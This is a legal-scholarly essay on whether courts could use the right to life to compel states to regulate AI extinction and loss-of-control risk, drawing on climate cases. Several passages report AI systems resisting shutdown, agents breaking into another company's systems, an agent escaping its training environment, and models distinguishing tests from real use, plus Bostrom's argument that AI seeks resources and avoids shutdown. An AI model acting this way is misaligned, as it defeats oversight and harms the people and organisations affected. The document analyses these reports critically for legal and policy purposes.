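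The court said Italy should have begun with a comprehensive assessment of the pollution, then managed the risks it found, studied the effects on health, combated the dumping and informed the public. It also gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to draw up a full strategy, with independent monitoring and a public information platform. Judges who found a similar duty for AI would probably also require the government to begin with an assessment, and leave the choice between licensing, testing and stricter limits largely to the government.

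### Cost, speculation and the burden of proof

Critics of precaution object that it neglects the drawbacks of regulation. The law professor John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is not, so governments should wait to regulate until they know more. Others warn that precautionary rules would slow economic growth and social progress. Many of these critics draw on *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing because they forbid both an activity that might do harm and a ban on that activity, since the ban might do harm too.

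Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration requires measures to be cost-effective but does not require their benefits to exceed their costs. They also point out that Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. He accepts "a large margin of safety" in these cases and proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for them.

The reply means that the critics can't cite Sunstein in support on this point, but it doesn't settle how much regulation is enough. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and somebody still has to choose that level. Compulsory testing before release and a ban on training larger models could both be cost-effective ways to reach very different levels of safety.

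Regulation may also lead to deaths if it delays new medicines. Druzin and colleagues themselves mention that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, encourages states to use AI against disease outbreaks. They say that no scientific or military aim could justify a project that ended in human extinction. That is hard to dispute, but governments have to decide about projects that carry some unknown chance of extinction, and they have to weigh that chance against the benefits.

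McGinnis's advice to wait is easier to answer, because it is sound only if better evidence arrives before the harm does. Druzin and colleagues recall the climate negotiations of 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador told delegates that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They think this is truer of AI than of climate change, because climate change leaves some room for trial and error, whereas people may not be able to regain control of AI once they have lost it.

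Another objection is that the danger is imaginary. The technology lobby group Chamber of Progress complained that a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would force developers "to engage in speculative fiction". Druzin and colleagues answer mainly that many leading experts are worried. That alone would not have satisfied the German judges in the collider case, who wanted a coherent account of how the disaster would happen.

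They take their account of how AI could harm people largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A highly capable system that pursues almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. It may then harm people without hostility, because they are in the way. Bostrom's best-known example is a system that turns everything it can reach, including human beings, into paper clips. This part of the article rested mostly on thought experiments when it appeared, but a claimant today could add some observations of real systems.

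Druzin and colleagues' boldest proposal is to reverse the burden of proof. They think it would be logical to keep AI products off the market until their developers fully understand the potential harm, including any existential threat. There are precedents for such a reversal. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, for example, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would not endanger human health. Reversing the burden also makes practical sense, because the developer has most of the information.

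However, they concede that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them, the International Court of Justice declined to infer that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. A rule requiring full understanding of how a model works would also ban all of today's leading models, because nobody fully understands them. A duty to disclose test results would address the same imbalance of information and be easier to defend.

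### The scientific evidence on AI

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the judges had the IPCC's reports and measurements of existing harm, and the government disputed neither. The evidence on AI has improved a good deal since Druzin and colleagues wrote their article, but it is still weaker on each of these points.

AI now has two bodies that resemble the IPCC. One produces the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February. The states that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned this series of reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. But Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content.

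According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the AI systems of early 2026 could not yet cause a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which makes it more likely that dangerous abilities will go unnoticed before release.

The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. In its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to regulate AI but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. The ambassador from Vanuatu made a similar point in 1991, but it now comes from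 a scientific body with a UN mandate.

The panel's more specific findings concern control. It wrote that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and found that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the panel sees no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. For a court, this would show that safety is not assured, but it would not establish that a catastrophe is likely.

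In September the panel assessed the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It announced its findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for a loss of control: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three came together in a real system in this incident. The panel concluded that stopping the agents was "no assurance" that people can reliably control such agents today. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will remain controllable.

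A claimant can therefore cite an actual event and an independent assessment of it, which nobody could do in 2025. The event helps to rebut the charge that loss of control over AI is speculative fiction. It is much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, because nobody died and a long series of further steps would have to follow before humanity died out.

Neither body has quite the standing of the IPCC. Governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's reports line by line, so they can hardly dispute them in court afterwards. The UN panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This protects the panel from political pressure, but it also allows a government that dislikes a finding to say it never agreed to it. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, which is one of the ways AI might kill very large numbers of people.

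### What the surveys measure

Druzin and colleagues relied on surveys from 2022. In one, over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Papers published in 2026 still use a larger survey from 2023 for comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that this survey covered 2,778 AI researchers and included several versions of a question about extinction. For one version, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. At least half put the probability at 5% or lower, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean.

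If a court accepts these numbers as evidence, they are far too high for it to dismiss the danger as fantasy. An engineer who thought a dam had a 5% chance of bursting would not be allowed to fill it. But the engineer would have calculations and a record of other dams, whereas the researchers gave their personal judgment about something that has never happened. Expertise in building AI systems does not necessarily make someone good at forecasting their effects.

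The question also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive. A respondent who answered 10% might have thought extinction very unlikely and disempowerment fairly likely, or the reverse. The answers therefore don't give a probability for extinction alone, which a claim based on the right to life would need.

Other polls are even less useful as evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a similar question of people attending an event at Harvard. Their average estimate beforehand was 50.5%, but people who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) polled 241 AI models from 33 developers, and almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. Since the models learned from human writing, their answers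 probably reflect the human debate rather than add an independent opinion.

### What governments have acknowledged

Official statements matter in law mainly because a state is responsible only for dangers it knew or should have known about. In the Italian case, reports by parliament's commissions proved that the state had known about the danger for decades.

Governments would now find it hard to claim they were unaware of the warnings about AI. In September 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When the UN panel published its report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). The UN's envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the realities the report described "impossible to set aside", according to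 the United Nations. The UN human rights chief's speech followed that September.

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have also begun to address the risk, though neither has accepted a legal duty to do so. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They agreed to this under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival.

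Such statements could help a claimant show what governments knew, but they are weak evidence that the danger is real, because politicians and party journals are repeating what some scientists say. Unlike Switzerland's climate commitments, they also give judges no promise to hold a state to, since voluntary undertakings by companies do not bind the United States and an essay does not bind China.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closer to a commitment, because it is a treaty. Druzin and colleagues criticise it for not specifically addressing existential risk. But it requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. This duty to examine the question, without a prescribed answer, resembles the first duty that the Strasbourg court imposed on Italy. It would be much easier to challenge a government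 that had read the UN panel's warnings and still made no assessment of its own than one that had investigated the danger and chosen moderate rules.

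## Extinction as a rights impact

A court can fault a government for ignoring the danger of extinction only if someone with standing brings the case. Nobody can sue for generations that would never be born, so the claimant has to be a living person who complains about the danger to her own life.

### The risk to one living person

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of AI killing every human being within the next ten years. A nurse in Hanover who would otherwise live through those ten years then has a 1% chance of being killed by AI. If a catastrophe is equally dangerous to everyone, the general rule is:

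risk to one person = probability of the catastrophe × share of people it kills

In the case of extinction the share is 1, so each person's risk equals the probability of extinction.

Spread over ten years, the nurse's risk is about one in a thousand per year. Road accidents in Germany kill a little under 3,000 people a year, or about one inhabitant in 30,000. The hypothetical AI risk is therefore about thirty times as high, and few people doubt that the state must regulate traffic. Even if the chance of extinction were only 0.1%, AI would be about three times as dangerous to the nurse as the roads. Because these figures measure the risk to a living person, the argument does not depend on future generations.

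The same risk can be expressed in years of life lost. If the nurse is 30 and would otherwise live another 50 years, a 1% chance of dying soon costs her half a year on average. A man of 80 with nine years left loses about a month, and a small child with 78 years left loses more than nine months. If the danger is thirty years away, the man of 80 would lose almost nothing. The Strasbourg court's idea of intergenerational burden-sharing covers the generations now living, so a court could take this inequality into account even if nobody were born later.

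The calculation does not give the probability of extinction, and neither do the surveys of AI researchers, because their questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. The calculation also makes extinction look hardly worse than other mass deaths. A 1% chance that AI kills 99 people in 100 gives the nurse a 0.99% chance of dying, which is practically the same to her as the 1% chance she would face if AI killed everyone at the same odds.

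Many people think that treating extinction as a rights impact misses what matters most. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history. *Human rights and climate risks for future generations* (Herrler, 2022) starts from a related point that Michael Sandel made in 1986. Sandel wrote that a nuclear war could bring "a loss beyond the loss of lives", and that the language of individual rights cannot express it.

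Leaving this loss out makes the case easier to prove. It is much harder to show how AI could kill the last survivors in remote places than how it could kill most people. The nurse does not have to show how AI could kill those survivors, because she would probably be dead before them.

### A complaint in Karlsruhe

A person can lodge a constitutional complaint that Germany is doing too little to protect her life even if everyone else faces the same danger. In *Neubauer*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht contrasted this rule with EU law, under which people who challenge a general measure must show that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. Families who wanted stricter EU climate targets failed that test in 2019. Nobody could pass it in a case about extinction, because extinction would affect everyone in the same way.

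The nurse would also have to explain why she is complaining now. The Bundesverfassungsgericht let the young complainants in *Neubauer* bring their case early because a later complaint "might be futile". A complaint after extinction would be impossible, because no one would be left to bring it.

But the court found one complaint premature. Some complainants argued that the Act gave ministers too much freedom to set emission limits after 2030. The court held that this did not yet affect their right to protection, because they could challenge a bad ordinance once it was issued. The nurse would therefore have to identify the point after which nobody could correct the state's mistake.

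That point is harder to identify for AI than for CO2. Every tonne of CO2 permanently uses up part of the carbon budget, whereas a developer can still delete a dangerous system as long as it controls every copy. The government could say that there is time to intervene until a system escapes or someone publishes it. The nurse could answer that nobody may notice in time. Her answer would be persuasive if she had evidence that developers sometimes discover what a system can do only after releasing it.

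She would also need to give a coherent account of the danger, which the woman in the collider case could not do. If she had one, the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe would probably hear her complaint. To hear a complaint, the court requires only that a violation of the complainant's rights be possible, and in *Neubauer* it was enough that serious harm within the complainants' lifetimes could not be ruled out.

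### A complaint in Strasbourg

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights described its function as "by definition reactive rather than proactive". If it never made exceptions for future violations, nobody could complain about extinction, because no applicant would be left afterwards. The Court has also warned against applying the test for who counts as a victim in a "rigid, mechanical and inflexible way", so the nurse could ask for an exception. She would still have to pass the two-part test for individuals, or something like it.

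The first part requires a high intensity of exposure. Death is the most severe harm the court could consider, but the judges also look at how probable and remote the harm is and whether the risk is "localised or general". The risk of extinction is general because extinction would affect everyone.

It is unclear whether an applicant's exposure must be high in itself or higher than other people's. If a 1% risk of death is high enough, the first reading would make everyone in Europe a victim, while the second would exclude everyone because they all face the same risk. The court designed the test to pick out a few people who suffer particularly badly from climate change, and the judges would probably refuse to recognise everyone as a victim, as they did in that context.

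The nurse has a stronger case on the second part of the test, a pressing need for individual protection. The four Swiss women failed partly because they could adapt. One of them stayed indoors on hot days with the blinds down and the air conditioning on, and Ruth Schaub went to the shops earlier in the day. The nurse can't do anything comparable against extinction, and neither can a hospital or a city council. The government might object that she does not need *individual* protection, since any measure that saved her would save everyone. But cutting emissions also protects everyone, and the court did not reject the women's claims for that reason.

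If the nurse passed both parts of the test, she could probably rely on the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights said that when an individual meets the test in a climate case, Article 2 should also apply if there is a serious risk of "a significant decline in a person's life expectancy". On the invented figures, the nurse loses half a year on average, but she will in fact lose either fifty years or nothing. Judges who had gradual harm from heat in mind might not accept the average as a decline in her life expectancy.

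### What the Italian waste case adds

The judgment on toxic waste in Campania shows that a large number of potential victims does not always defeat a case. *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) notes that 52% of the region's population lives in the polluted zone, yet the court did not ask long-term residents to prove what had caused their illnesses.

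The court could limit the number of victims because Italy had drawn up a list of affected municipalities. It rejected applicants who lived outside them, even though the list was not exhaustive and air and water carry pollution across municipal borders. Sefkow-Werner criticises the court for relying on this list, since the same judgment blamed the authorities for not investigating the affected territory properly. For extinction, a government's list would have to include the whole country, so it could not limit the number of victims in this way.

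The evidence would also be different. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Focus on climate change*, the Italian case was the first in which the court used epidemiological studies to establish an imminent risk to life. Epidemiologists compare how often people fall ill or die in different places or periods. They could study harm that AI has already done, but they have no rates of human extinction to compare. The nurse would have to rely on tests of AI systems, accounts of how a disaster could happen and expert judgment.

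### Whether an association could complain for her

The Swiss association won its case without having to show that any of its members was a victim, so people worried about extinction might set up their own association. It could easily meet most of the court's conditions. It also would not have to limit itself to its members' interests, because the Swiss association's statutes mention the general public and future generations.

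The lenient rules, however, apply only to climate change, which ECHR Blog (2025) calls a "strictly defined area", so the court turned away the associations in the Italian case. The judges found no other "special considerations" that would justify an exception, and Sefkow-Werner notes that they did not explain what such considerations might be.

The reasons behind the Italian decision leave some room for argument. The associations' members could complain themselves, and some did. In a separate opinion, Judge Krenc agreed with the result because the court had made it fairly easy for individuals to qualify as victims, after making it very hard in the Swiss case. If the court told the nurse that she was not a victim because everyone faces the same risk, this justification for turning associations away would no longer apply. Judge Serghides would have applied the climate rules to Campania anyway,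 because he thought that widespread pollution with possible effects over several generations also raised the issue of intergenerational burden-sharing.

A government could reply that AI is not much like climate change, which the European Court of Human Rights treated differently from ordinary pollution partly because greenhouse gases have no single source. The most advanced AI comes from a small number of developers, but like climate change it may endanger everyone. The nature of the source decides what a state can regulate, whereas standing depends on who is exposed. The climate cases are therefore the better comparison on standing, but the court would have to reverse a very recent decision to accept that comparison.

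An older exception covers victims who are too vulnerable to act for themselves. In 2014 the court let an organisation complain on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu, a young man with severe disabilities who had died in a Romanian psychiatric hospital. This exception would not apply to the nurse, because she can submit her own application. People who have not been born cannot apply for themselves, but they have no Convention rights for an association to defend, so it would not apply to them either.

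In Germany, an association could not bring the complaint. Two environmental associations in *Neubauer* tried to complain as "advocates of nature", but the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that the constitution does not provide for this kind of standing. This would matter less than in Strasbourg, because a German court would not reject the nurse's own complaint just because many other people are affected too.

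### A burden that nobody would bear

Both climate judgments also give some weight to future generations, but this may not help an argument about extinction, because the judges were thinking of people who will exist and suffer. Those people will endure more heat, have less freedom to emit CO2, or pay for work that earlier generations put off. Extinction would prevent later generations from existing. In the earlier example of the block of flats, the people who buy there in ten years will have to pay for the neglected roof. If the building burns down, there will be no later owners to share the cost with.

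The German court made the same assumption when it said that the state must spare later generations "radical abstinence". It also derived from the right to life an objective duty to protect future generations, which it considered especially important where processes are irreversible. A lawyer could argue that this duty applies most strongly to extinction, the most irreversible outcome, but protecting the lives of people who will be born is different from ensuring that they are born. A falling birth rate, for example, does not violate anyone's right to life.

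Herrler argues that people alive today have moral duties based on the human rights of people who will live in the future. He follows the philosopher Derek Bell, who points out that duties always come before the effects they are meant to prevent. A builder who puts up a school with a wall that will collapse in twenty years does wrong now, even though the children it will hurt have not been born. Herrler makes three assumptions:

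- people with human rights will live on Earth in the future;
- what people do today can affect those rights;
- this is particularly true of rights to basic needs, such as food, water and a safe place to live, which are unlikely to change.

Extinction would make the first assumption false. Herrler replies that existential risks do not threaten future people's status as rights holders, only the living conditions they need to exercise those rights. This is a good answer if people still live on an almost uninhabitable planet, but it does not work if there are no people left, because people who never exist cannot be harmed.

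His other main argument is that failing to act on climate change can amount to discrimination, because it puts people at a disadvantage for having been born later. This argument has the same limit, since nobody would be at a disadvantage after extinction.

Future people are still relevant, however. An AI system that could kill everyone could probably also kill half of humanity and leave the survivors' children in a ruined world. Those children would bear a burden in the ordinary sense, so Herrler's argument could apply to them. A claim based on them would be about disasters that people survive.

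### The non-identity problem

Parfit described a separate difficulty, the non-identity problem. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two, the people who exist are different from those who would have existed otherwise.

Suppose a country decides to keep burning coal instead of rebuilding its power supply. In 2180 a woman lives there in terrible heat, but her life is still worth living. If the country had given up coal, her great-grandparents would probably never have met, and she would not exist. It is therefore hard to say the decision made her worse off, although most people feel it wronged her.

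One answer is that a person can have a right to certain conditions even if she could not have existed under better ones. Herrler starts from the premise that people have human rights "regardless of their identity" as soon as they are born. Just as a landlord owes the next tenant a working boiler, whoever that tenant is, the country owed a habitable climate to whoever would live there in 2180.

Extinction would leave no one whose situation could be better or worse. By contrast, a woman alive in 2180 can complain about a climate policy, even if it is unclear whether the policy made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A landlord may owe a boiler to whoever the future tenant turns out to be, but this reasoning doesn't extend to extinction, because a landlord who demolishes the house has no future tenant to owe one to. A right to be born would fill this gap, but couples who decided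 not to have children would then be violating it.

The non-identity problem does not weaken the nurse's complaint either. She already exists, so a disaster that killed her would make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

### The dispute over future generations

In February 2023 a group of human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which go further than the courts in Karlsruhe and Strasbourg. The Principles argue that human rights law has never been limited to people alive today, and that future generations therefore have human rights too. They do not bind states, and neither court has adopted this view.

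Even the Maastricht Principles would not give a right to people whom extinction prevented from existing. They define future generations as those that do not exist yet but will, which excludes a generation that never comes into existence. They also state that embryos and foetuses have no right to be born, so that nobody can use the Principles against abortion.

In *Against Future Generations* (2022), Stephen Humphreys, a professor of international law, argues that appeals to future generations in climate law draw attention away from people who are already suffering, many of them in poorer countries. He also objects that these appeals make humanity sound like one family passing on an inheritance, when some living people have caused far more of the damage than others.

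Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla replied in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023) that concern for later generations has long been part of many legal traditions, including those of Indigenous peoples, and that communities already suffering from climate change often appeal to it themselves. They think lawyers do not have to choose between present and future victims.

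Humphreys's objection is also valid for AI, since a campaign about the trillions of people who might one day live can easily neglect those whom AI is harming now. But it does not affect the nurse's claim, because she is alive and asks for protection for herself.

Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors are right that present and future people often need the same measures, such as those that prevent extinction. But the two groups' interests can conflict over how much risk to accept. A patient with an incurable disease might accept a 1% risk of extinction from faster AI research if it gave her a good chance of a cure. People who would otherwise be born in 2100 would gain nothing from her recovery and might never exist. A court that considered only the rights of living people would have no reason to count that loss.

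### Whether causing extinction wrongs anyone

Philosophers disagree about what would be wrong with causing human extinction, apart from the deaths. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, compares several answers and asks whether they could be useful in debates about climate justice. Longtermists, who think improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, emphasise the value of the good lives people could still live. On this view, extinction would be an enormous loss, but it is hard to identify anyone who would suffer it.

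Johann Frick believes that humanity itself has value because of its capacities for language, morality, art and science, and that this gives each generation a reason to keep humanity going even if extinction would hurt nobody. McLaughlin is sceptical. He thinks the duty to prevent suffering is far more important in any realistic scenario, and he worries that a list of what makes humanity valuable may reflect the ideals of one culture. Frick's view also poses a legal problem, because a reason to preserve something valuable does not give any particular person a right. A country may have excellent reasons to preserve a medieval cathedral, but those reasons alone do not give the cathedral's admirers a human right to it.

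Samuel Scheffler's argument is closer to a rights claim because it concerns the living. He imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so humanity will die out without anyone dying early. Scheffler thinks most people would still become apathetic. A scientist might see no point in cancer research that will take fifty years, and even activities without such distant goals might lose their value. If he is right, extinction could harm people who would be dead before it happened.

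A claimant could argue that the prospect of extinction harms her well-being, which the Strasbourg court protects under the right to private life. The evidence for such harm is mixed. McLaughlin cites research in which young people's distress about climate change went together with the belief that humanity is doomed. He also notes that their fear and anger have generally not led to the paralysis Scheffler predicts, and that they may be afraid mainly for themselves and their families. A court would want to know how seriously the prospect of extinction affected this particular claimant, and would probably not accept that a frightening forecast alone violates her rights.

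Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) comes closest to how the two courts reason. As a contractualist, she judges actions by whether people could reasonably object to the principles behind them, and only people who exist at some time can object. On her account, causing extinction wrongs people by killing them, making them suffer or distressing them, but not by preventing others from being born.

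### Why the successful argument in *Neubauer* does not fit

The nurse could not simply repeat the argument that won in *Neubauer*. The young Germans in that case could argue that the state had already made later laws unavoidable, and that those laws would restrict their freedom, including how they travel and heat their homes. The nurse fears extinction, which would leave no parliament to pass such laws and no one whose freedom they could restrict.

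She could instead object to what the state may have to do to *prevent* extinction. Suppose Germany does nothing for years, and the danger becomes so acute that the government has to shut down data centres and search private homes for powerful chips. Earlier and milder rules might have avoided this. But her complaint would be about the searches, and extinction would only explain why the state had ordered them. It would also fail, as the claims against the carmakers did, because no law sets a binding total that makes these restrictions inevitable.

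The remaining argument is the duty of protection, which failed in *Neubauer*. The nurse can bring this claim in her own name, because the Bundesverfassungsgericht treats a breach of the state's duty to protect life as a violation of the individual's own right. She would not have to rely on the objective duty towards future generations, but the judges would apply the lenient test.

She would have one advantage over the young Germans, whose argument failed partly because Germany might still adapt to a warmer world. Nobody can adapt to extinction, so the government would have to rely entirely on prevention. The court thought adaptation alone would not be enough even against climate change, so it would surely consider a plan completely inadequate if it covered only what to do after an AI system had begun to kill people on a large scale.

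The German government could answer that EU law already imposes safety duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and that in *Neubauer* a treaty and a law that parliament could still tighten were enough. The nurse could reply that AI has no counterpart to the Paris Agreement. But under the lenient test, the judges would probably accept the existing rules unless she could show that those rules do not address the specific way she says AI could kill her.

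## Loss of control as a rights impact

If people lost control of AI, they could still be alive, with a parliament that passes laws and freedoms that those laws could restrict. The argument that won in *Neubauer* depends on all three, so it fits loss of control better than it fits extinction.

Suppose the state sets few conditions on how people use AI. By 2040 the nurse's hospital, the electricity grid, the banks and the benefit offices all depend on systems that their operators can't reliably correct, and the staff who knew how to manage without them have retired. Then the systems start making harmful decisions. The government could shut them down, but it would have to ration electricity, postpone operations and forbid businesses to use the software they run on, much like the "emergency stop" that the young complainants feared in *Neubauer*. Or it could leave the systems running, and people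 would live indefinitely under decisions nobody can change. The nurse loses much of her freedom either way. She could argue that today's permissive rules are already using up that freedom, as the German climate statute did.

However, only the shutdown would be a restriction imposed by the state, as the German doctrine requires. If the government leaves the systems running, the nurse has an ordinary claim to protection under the lenient test. If nobody can shut them down, there will be no shutdown for her to challenge. The argument therefore works best for a society that can still switch off its AI, but only with ruinous consequences.

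### A limit on capability is not a budget

In *Neubauer*, a carbon budget linked the emissions allowed now to restrictions later. AI has no equivalent budget, but its developers have begun to discuss a numerical limit.

The idea comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments, so a lower score is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

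OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7), and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have reached a concrete milestone in monitoring what AI systems do.

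On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that in effect "there are no limits". That is a fair description of the proposal's legal content, because it sets no threshold that a developer could breach.

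Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan expects that developers who capped only loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The Rupture Brief adds that he, unlike OpenAI, proposed outside evaluators who would work inside the companies.

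The scores are also hard to compare because each company tests on its own code and divides text into fragments differently. A model that reads "elephant" letter by letter can easily guess the last letter, whereas a model that reads whole words has to guess the whole word. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more fragments per word, so its models would look closer to a common limit than they are. OpenAI employees answered that it is easy to adjust for this.

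Even with better measurement, the limit would apply to each AI model separately, like a speed limit for cars, and would not be a budget that developers share. If Germany emits a tonne of CO2, the world can emit one tonne less, but if OpenAI trains a model just below an agreed limit, Anthropic may still train one too.

Nor has anyone shown that people lose control of AI when a model's loss, or any other measure of its capability, reaches a particular level. The judges in *Neubauer* could tolerate large uncertainties because scientists agreed that a carbon budget exists and disagreed only about its size. A court that looked for a threshold for loss of control would be in a worse position than the Dutch judges who could not determine the percentage by which Shell had to cut its emissions.

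A cap on computing power would resemble a carbon budget more closely, because countries could count the total and divide it among themselves. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers such caps to limits on what models can do. But a member of the evaluation group METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. The same amount of computing power therefore produces a more capable model every year, whereas a tonne of CO2 causes about the same warming whenever people emit it.

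Time is a better candidate for something that runs out. In *Neubauer*, the Bundesverfassungsgericht called the remaining time "a key factor" in how severe later restrictions would be. With enough warning, a hospital can keep its old procedures working, and engineers can develop better ways to correct AI systems. There are signs that this time is short, though they do not measure how much is left. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then fell steeply by GPT-6.2. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing AI systems to become less reliable as the loss falls.

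### A rule that would force the state to act

The nurse also needs a legal rule that will compel the state to restrict her freedom later. Hong, writing in Verfassungsblog, says these restrictions must be "legally inevitable", a phrase from one of the court's later climate decisions. Article 20a made them inevitable in *Neubauer*, but it protects animals and the natural foundations of life, so it has little to do with AI beyond the electricity and water that data centres use.

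The duty of protection might take the place of Article 20a. The Bundesverfassungsgericht wrote that the state would have to impose the later emission cuts both because of Article 20a and because it must protect people against climate change, and Hong counts both among the decisive reasons for the result. If AI systems endangered lives in 2040, the state would have to act, but it could choose how. It might pay for repairs, train people to run the grid by hand or switch to another supplier, and none of these would have to restrict the nurse's freedom. To stop warming, by contrast, the state eventually has to stop nearly all CO2 emissions.

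The constitution's guarantee of democracy is a stronger substitute. Under Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people. Article 79(3) forbids parliament to abolish this principle even by amending the constitution, whereas a two-thirds majority could repeal Article 20a. If AI systems were making official decisions that no elected body could correct, the state would arguably have to take those decisions back, even if that caused severe disruption. An emergency stop would be the only option left, because leaving the systems running would be unlawful. No other argument about AI comes as close to the reasoning in *Neubauer*, though this one would require a new reading of Article 20. It would also cover only state authority, such as the benefit offices, the police and the courts, so the banks could go on using systems that nobody can correct.

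### Irreversible steps and a missing law

Most steps towards dependence on AI are reversible at first. A hospital that buys a scheduling system in 2027 can go back to its old one in 2028. By 2040 it may have neither the old software nor anyone who remembers how to use it, even though no single purchase made the change irreversible. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download is more like emitting CO2, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

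A government would probably cite OpenAI's conduct to show that people can still stop. The company paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its training environment, at what it called "a real competitive cost". The nurse could reply that one company's voluntary pause does not bind its rivals. She could also point out that the court let the young Germans complain because future harm could be "set into irreversible motion today". For standing, at least, she would not have to prove that irreversible harm was already in motion.

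Her complaint that no law exists is harder to sustain. The young Germans could challenge a statute that allowed definite amounts of emissions, but the Bundesverfassungsgericht ruled that a separate claim, that the state had failed to act after passing the statute, was inadmissible. In Germany, people may generally do whatever no law forbids, so a developer does not need a statute's permission to build a dangerous system. If parliament has not legislated on the subject, the nurse is complaining that it failed to protect her, and the lenient test applies again.

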